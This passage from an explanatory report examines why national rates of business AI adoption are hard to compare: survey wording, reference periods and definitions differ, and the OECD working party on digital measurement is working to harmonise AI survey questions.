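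The economists then applied the European relationship between the two measures to the United States. They estimated that if 7% of American firms used AI in production, about 34% would use it for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands. They concluded that the American rate was low largely because of how the question was worded, citing as further evidence the jump in the BTOS rate when the wording changed.

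The conclusion is right about the direction, but the 34% is probably too high. The Census Bureau's change of wording provided a direct test of the estimate. By October 2025 the production rate had reached 10%, from which the European relationship predicts 45.4% under the new wording. The actual rate under the new wording was 17%, an increase by a factor of 1.7, far below the predicted factor of nearly five.

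The St. Louis Fed suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from Eurostat's list, because naming eight technologies reminds respondents of uses they would overlook in a general question. That is plausible, and extra BTOS questions with longer lists produced higher rates. But the 7% and the 4% are also not equivalent, because "production" is narrower in Eurostat's survey than in the old BTOS question. Eurostat's 2021 form illustrated production processes with predictive maintenance, defect detection, drones and assembly robots. An American law firm that drafted contracts with AI could answer "yes" to the BTOS because it was producing a service, but a European one would probably have ticked administration instead. Multiplying the American figure by a European ratio therefore exaggerates the result.

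### Reference period and definition

For a given group of businesses, a longer reference period can only raise the rate. Comparing Canada and the United States gives a rough idea of how much. In 2025 both countries asked about AI in production, but Canada asked about a 12-month period and the United States about a two-week period. Canada's rate was 12.2%, and the G7's figure for the United States was 9.25%. Canada's rate was about three points higher, as expected, but actual AI use may also differ between the countries.

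A year later the two rates were almost identical, at 19.2% in Canada and 19.5% in the United States in early May. In the meantime, however, the Census Bureau had broadened its question and Statistics Canada had not. When survey questions differ, neither similar nor different rates are good evidence of how AI use compares between countries.

France's figures show how much the definition of AI can affect the rate. For 2018, its statistical office defined AI as all technologies that computerise mental tasks traditionally done by people, including "decision support", and 11.4% of firms with 10 or more employees counted as AI users. In 2023, under Eurostat's list of technologies, 5.9% did. AI use in France is very unlikely to have halved in five years, so most of the fall must come from the change of definition and question. For example, a firm with an automated credit check built on fixed rules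 could have counted in 2018 but not in 2023.

Survey methods can have a similar effect within a single country. The G7 puts AI use among large British firms at 13% to 28%, depending on the survey. If one country's rate is twice another's and the two use different surveys, the methods could account for the entire difference.

### Differences that are probably real

The most convincing evidence of real differences comes from countries that use the same survey. In 2024, Eurostat's survey found AI in 19.8% of German firms and 8.2% of Italian ones, using the same threshold and list of technologies. Translation and interviewing may vary a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 11.6 points. Germany's greater number of large firms does not explain the gap either, because German rates were higher among small firms (16.9%, compared with under 10% in Italy), medium-sized ones (28.2% and about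 15%) and large ones (48.2% and 32.5%).

Industry mix is another real difference between countries, but its effect on national rates is fairly small. Across the OECD in 2024, 44.5% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 7.2% of construction firms. At those rates, if one country had five more information and communication firms and five fewer construction firms per 100 businesses than another, its national rate would be 1.9 percentage points higher. For industry mix alone to explain Germany's lead over Italy, Germany would need about 31 more information and communication firms and 31 fewer construction firms per 100 businesses than Italy.

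Earlier digitisation probably matters more. Li and Liu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, used the 2019 and 2021 digital technology surveys to compare firms that were similar in other respects. Firms that used data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to use AI, and firms with advanced robotics were 8.1 points more likely. These differences are large, given that only about 4% of Canadian businesses used AI at the time. Firms in the information and cultural industries were only 1.5 points more likely to use AI than similar firms in manufacturing, which suggests that such industries lead mainly because their firms already have the data and tools.

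Some of the effect of data analytics may come from the definition, because respondents can classify the same software as either analytics or machine learning. The link between earlier digitisation and AI use may also have weakened since 2021, because a firm can use a chatbot without a database or robots. But countries whose firms digitised early had a real advantage in the years that most of the older rates cover.

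American firms may be more likely than European firms to use AI, although the published rates suggest the opposite. The OECD average for 2025, which covers mostly European countries, was 20.2%, while the BTOS rate for November of that year was 17.3%. But American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI in their jobs, and the St. Louis Fed attributes much of that lead to the make-up of the workforce and to how firms are managed. Surveys of workers give large employers more weight, so they do not prove that a larger share of American firms uses AI, but they do make it unsafe to conclude from the published rates that American firms are behind.

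## How is the OECD working party trying to make the figures comparable?

The OECD's Working Party on Digital Economics, Measurement and Analysis (DEMA) deals with this problem. Its members are delegates from national governments, many of them from statistical offices. DEMA agrees on definitions and recommends survey questions, but each national office decides what to do with them.

DEMA works under what the OECD now calls the Digital Policy Committee. Delegates to the committee and its working parties help choose the work programme, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), so they have to weigh AI against other topics. DEMA started in the late 1990s as a statistical panel, then became the Working Party on Indicators for the Information Society. The OECD later renamed it MADE (Measurement and Analysis of the Digital Economy), and it had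 its present name by December 2024.

The OECD's work on e-commerce shows how slowly a definition can develop. The OECD set up an expert group in 1999, alongside a Eurostat task force, agreed on a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2009. Countries outside the OECD also accept the definition, according to *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy* (Benoit, 2023), one of an OECD economist's yearly updates to a United Nations working group. That pace suited e-commerce because online orders stayed much the same between 2001 and 2009, whereas AI has changed far more in eight years.

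### The OECD model survey

The working party's main tool is the OECD model survey, which has modules on topics such as internet access and online sales, each with its own definitions. OECD staff and delegates draft a module, and the working party discusses and approves it. National offices then copy as much of it as they like into their own surveys. If the results fit the OECD's indicators, the OECD adds them to its database.

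The current model survey, the second revision, dates from the mid-2010s and almost certainly has no AI module. In 2021 Ek and Montagnier wrote that AI had no official statistical definition, and in late 2025 the OECD was still working out what new AI modules should cover. The AI figures in the database therefore come from Eurostat's questions and whatever questions other countries chose to ask.

The database has a common layout. According to the OECD's *ICT Access and Use by Businesses*, an earlier description of the database, all countries' figures follow Eurostat's breakdowns unless otherwise noted for a country. Exceptions remain, and in December 2024 the OECD was still trying to align the business size classes.

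Eurostat has much more power over its survey, because EU law requires member states to supply the results. Eurostat writes one model questionnaire and gives national offices a manual to help them translate it. A country can't drop a compulsory question, even if it dislikes the wording or needs the space.

Even so, part of the European questionnaire is optional. Excluding background details about the firm, Eurostat's *Community Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2020* (2020) had 63 compulsory items and 25 optional ones, including all six on the internet of things. In the 2021 AI section, the items on seven technologies and seven purposes were compulsory, so the EU's legal requirement secures comparable figures on whether firms use AI. It does not secure them on how firms had acquired AI or why other firms had not adopted it, because those 14 items were optional.

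### Nine definitions of AI

Ek and Montagnier wrote their 2021 review for MADE, partly to find out how much the national surveys differed. They compared the key terms in the definitions from the OECD, Eurostat and seven countries.

| Feature | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|
| Some degree of autonomy | OECD, Eurostat, Canada, Sweden |
| Goals or objectives | OECD, Eurostat, Canada, Sweden |
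| The system's environment | OECD, Canada, Israel, Sweden |
| Prediction or foresight | OECD, Eurostat, Israel |
| Examples of AI | Eurostat, Denmark, France, Korea, Sweden |

The definitions used by the OECD, Eurostat, Canada and Sweden are similar. Japan's has none of the five features, and those of Denmark, France and Korea have only the examples. The OECD's definition came from a 2019 recommendation on AI policy and was not designed for questionnaires. Ek and Montagnier considered it rather abstract for people who must decide whether a piece of software counts as AI.

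Comparing key terms shows which definitions are similar, but not whether respondents would give the same answers. The Canadian and Swedish definitions are almost identical, except that Sweden's also lists applications such as fraud detection and recruitment software. A manager whose firm uses AI only to detect fraud might recognise that as AI more easily on the Swedish form.

Ek and Montagnier also point out that many respondents skip introductory texts. If so, a shared definition would improve comparability less than a shared question with the same boxes to tick.

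The review also compared the topics covered in eight questionnaires, from Eurostat, the United States and six other countries. All eight asked whether the business used AI, and seven asked for what purpose. Only three asked about specific AI technologies, two about AI's effects, one about the data that firms used, and one about the skills they needed.

Answers about the purpose of AI use don't match either. Eurostat and Israel asked mainly about business functions and tasks, such as marketing or logistics, while Canada, Japan and Korea asked about broader goals. A firm that plans its delivery routes with AI would tick "logistics" on Eurostat's form but perhaps "cost cutting" on Korea's, and nobody can convert one set of answers into the other afterwards.

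Ek and Montagnier recommended a measurement agenda with agreed definitions and methods, so that countries could compare AI use in firms. They also recommended a repository of statistically rigorous questions. The repository was less ambitious but could have helped sooner, because a national statistics office can use a question from it without waiting for every other country to accept it.

### What Statistics Sweden learned from 20 interviews

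The review includes evidence from Statistics Sweden, which cognitively tested its definition of AI with five public bodies and 15 firms of varying size, region and industry. Most participants understood the definition well, especially those in ICT firms and in parts of the public sector such as medicine.

People who didn't work directly with ICT or digital services were more likely to rely on the examples than on the definition. Respondents who knew little about AI needed examples to tell when it was part of a larger system, but some of them treated the list as a set of requirements. Statistics Sweden kept the examples and widened their range to include security systems and diagnostics. It also named technologies such as machine learning and computer vision, and changed some examples for public bodies.

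The tests also helped define what counted as use. Statistics Sweden asked only about intentional use, so it told respondents to exclude search engines, personal virtual assistants and mobile apps. It included experimental use because many applications were still in development. The US Annual Business Survey counted testing separately from use, so a firm running the same pilot project could be classed as an AI user in Sweden but only as a tester in the United States.

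Another difficulty was finding the right person to answer. Statistics Sweden put AI questions into a survey of ICT use sent to heads of IT, a survey of ICT spending sent to financial controllers, and a survey of research sent to research specialists. AI spending was hard to trace in company accounts, so the office told respondents to ask colleagues for help.

Twenty interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but can't show how common it is. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released, and today's respondents may know more about AI or think of it more narrowly, mainly as chatbots. The finding about examples probably still holds, because it concerns how people read forms.

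### Towards a handbook

MADE's meeting in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, made priorities of guidance on e-commerce and a way of ranking industries by how digital they are. AI was not a priority. By the end of 2024, it was the subject of one of three informal task teams for 2025–26, according to Benoit (2024) in that year's edition of *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy*. The other two dealt with health technologies and statistical standards.

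In April 2025 DEMA held a roundtable on measuring AI. The agenda covered existing definitions, use by businesses and individuals, the treatment of AI in national accounts, and alternatives to surveys. OECD staff then presented DEMA with an annotated outline for a handbook, which Benoit (2025), in the next edition of *OECD Work on Measuring E-commerce and the Digital Economy*, summarises. It deals with:

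- a definition of AI for statistical surveys;
- the technologies, purposes, objectives and outcomes that surveys should cover;
- questions for businesses, households and individuals;
- spending and investment.

The outline addresses several problems raised in the 2021 review. For example, it lists purposes separately from objectives, perhaps to distinguish business functions from broad goals such as cutting costs. A handbook could also serve the purpose of the proposed repository by including tested questions.

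DEMA planned a workshop for April 2026 on definitions of AI in ICT usage surveys. Benoit's account is from December 2025, so it does not cover the workshop's outcome or the handbook's publication date. A decision in April 2026 would take time to affect published rates. Eurostat had a final version of its 2021 questionnaire by April 2020. On a similar schedule, surveys could use a new definition in 2027 at the earliest, but 2028 is more realistic because national offices would first have to test and translate it.

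The OECD is also considering updates to its model surveys, including new modules based on the AI work. It plans to extend its data collection to EU countries, but only for new indicators in the model surveys, not for data those countries already send to Eurostat. If the OECD's AI module matches Eurostat's, figures from countries outside Europe that adopt it will be comparable with European figures. Otherwise, the OECD could end up with two measures of AI use that don't agree, and would still have far more data for the European one.

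A parallel group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has gone further on household surveys. It met five times between March and July 2025 and agreed on a common definition for people who design questionnaires and train interviewers. The ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) advises against using such technical language with respondents. The group found that broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" often fail. It recommended asking only about use that people are aware of, in specific activities or areas of life.

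Much of this advice should also work for businesses, although company surveys have the added problem that one employee answers for everyone. The advice supports using a list like Eurostat's rather than a single general question. But the ITU group warned that lists of activities need frequent updates, which make results harder to compare over time. Areas of use, such as education or work, are more stable, but respondents find it harder to connect them with particular tools. The group wanted more cognitive testing before choosing between activities and areas of use.

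The OECD also has a broader plan, the Going Digital Measurement Roadmap, which it first developed with its statistical bodies in 2019. The amended version from the OECD (2022) set out ten actions for measuring digital change. The 2026 edition, which The Living Library's *The OECD Going Digital Measurement Roadmap 2026* (2026) excerpts, also has ten. The 2026 edition calls for countries to agree on what to measure and how. Two of the main challenges it names are improving international comparability and making statistical systems respond quickly to new technology. For AI these aims conflict, because a country that updates its questions quickly will often end up asking different questions from other countries.

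### Running the same code on every country's data

Another group of OECD researchers uses a different method, which doesn't require countries to change their questions. They write a single statistical program, and experts in each country run it on the confidential answers of individual firms. The experts send back summary statistics and regression results but not the firms' records, and the researchers then check the results with the experts. Calvino (2026), in *AI, human capital and productivity*, calls this a distributed microdata approach.

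Calvino and Fontanelli used it to study AI in 2023. Calvino, Costa and Haerle followed in 2026 with *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI*, which covers AI and four other technologies in 15 countries, including Canada, Japan and Korea but not the United States. Most of the data come from official ICT usage surveys.

The method can remove some of the differences between published rates. If one country publishes a rate for firms with 10 or more employees and another for firms with 20 or more, the program can calculate both rates using the same minimum size. This would remove much of the distortion from size thresholds, as long as each survey covered the smaller firms. The program can also apply the same industry groups to every country.

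In all 15 countries, firms with 250 or more employees were more likely to use AI than the smallest firms in the study, after the researchers allowed for industry. Large firms' lead is therefore not just due to their being in more technical industries. The lead ranged from 5.0 percentage points in Korea to 37.5 in Belgium, but this range is much harder to interpret. In the study's comparison of technologies, the Korean data are from 2019 and the Belgian data from 2020 to 2023. The gap in percentage points also can't be large where few firms of any size use AI.

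Common code can standardise which businesses enter the adoption-rate formula, but it has to accept each yᵢ as the firm reported it. If a Korean manager answered "no" because all the examples were voice assistants, yᵢ is still 0. The code also can't supply answers to questions a country never asked, or data for missing size classes. Calvino notes, for example, that the 2023 study had no Korean results for firms with 10 to 19 employees. Weights can be a problem too, since the 2026 estimates of AI use by firm size are unweighted for Germany, Ireland and Korea.

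Where respondents ticked a separate box for each technology, researchers could make the national figures more comparable by counting only the technologies on every country's list. But only three of the eight questionnaires in the 2021 review had such a list.

### Why agreement is difficult

National offices have good reasons to keep their own questions. A country that adopts an OECD definition can compare its figures with other countries' but creates a break with its own earlier figures, and its government may care more about whether AI use is rising at home. Asking the old and new questions side by side for a while would solve this, but it makes the survey longer or splits the sample.

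The length of a questionnaire matters because businesses fill it in during working hours. If Eurostat had added its 2021 AI section to the 2020 questionnaire without removing anything, the section's 14 compulsory items would have made the compulsory part 22% longer. Countries without a dedicated ICT usage survey, such as the United States, have even less room for AI questions. An OECD recommendation also cannot override an executive order like the one that led to the Census Bureau's "Super Intelligence" question.

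AI technology also changes faster than the survey forms. Since the 2021 review, the OECD has added "content" to the outputs that an AI system can generate under its policy definition of AI. Image generators reached a wide public in 2022, but Eurostat's list still had no separate box for them in 2024.
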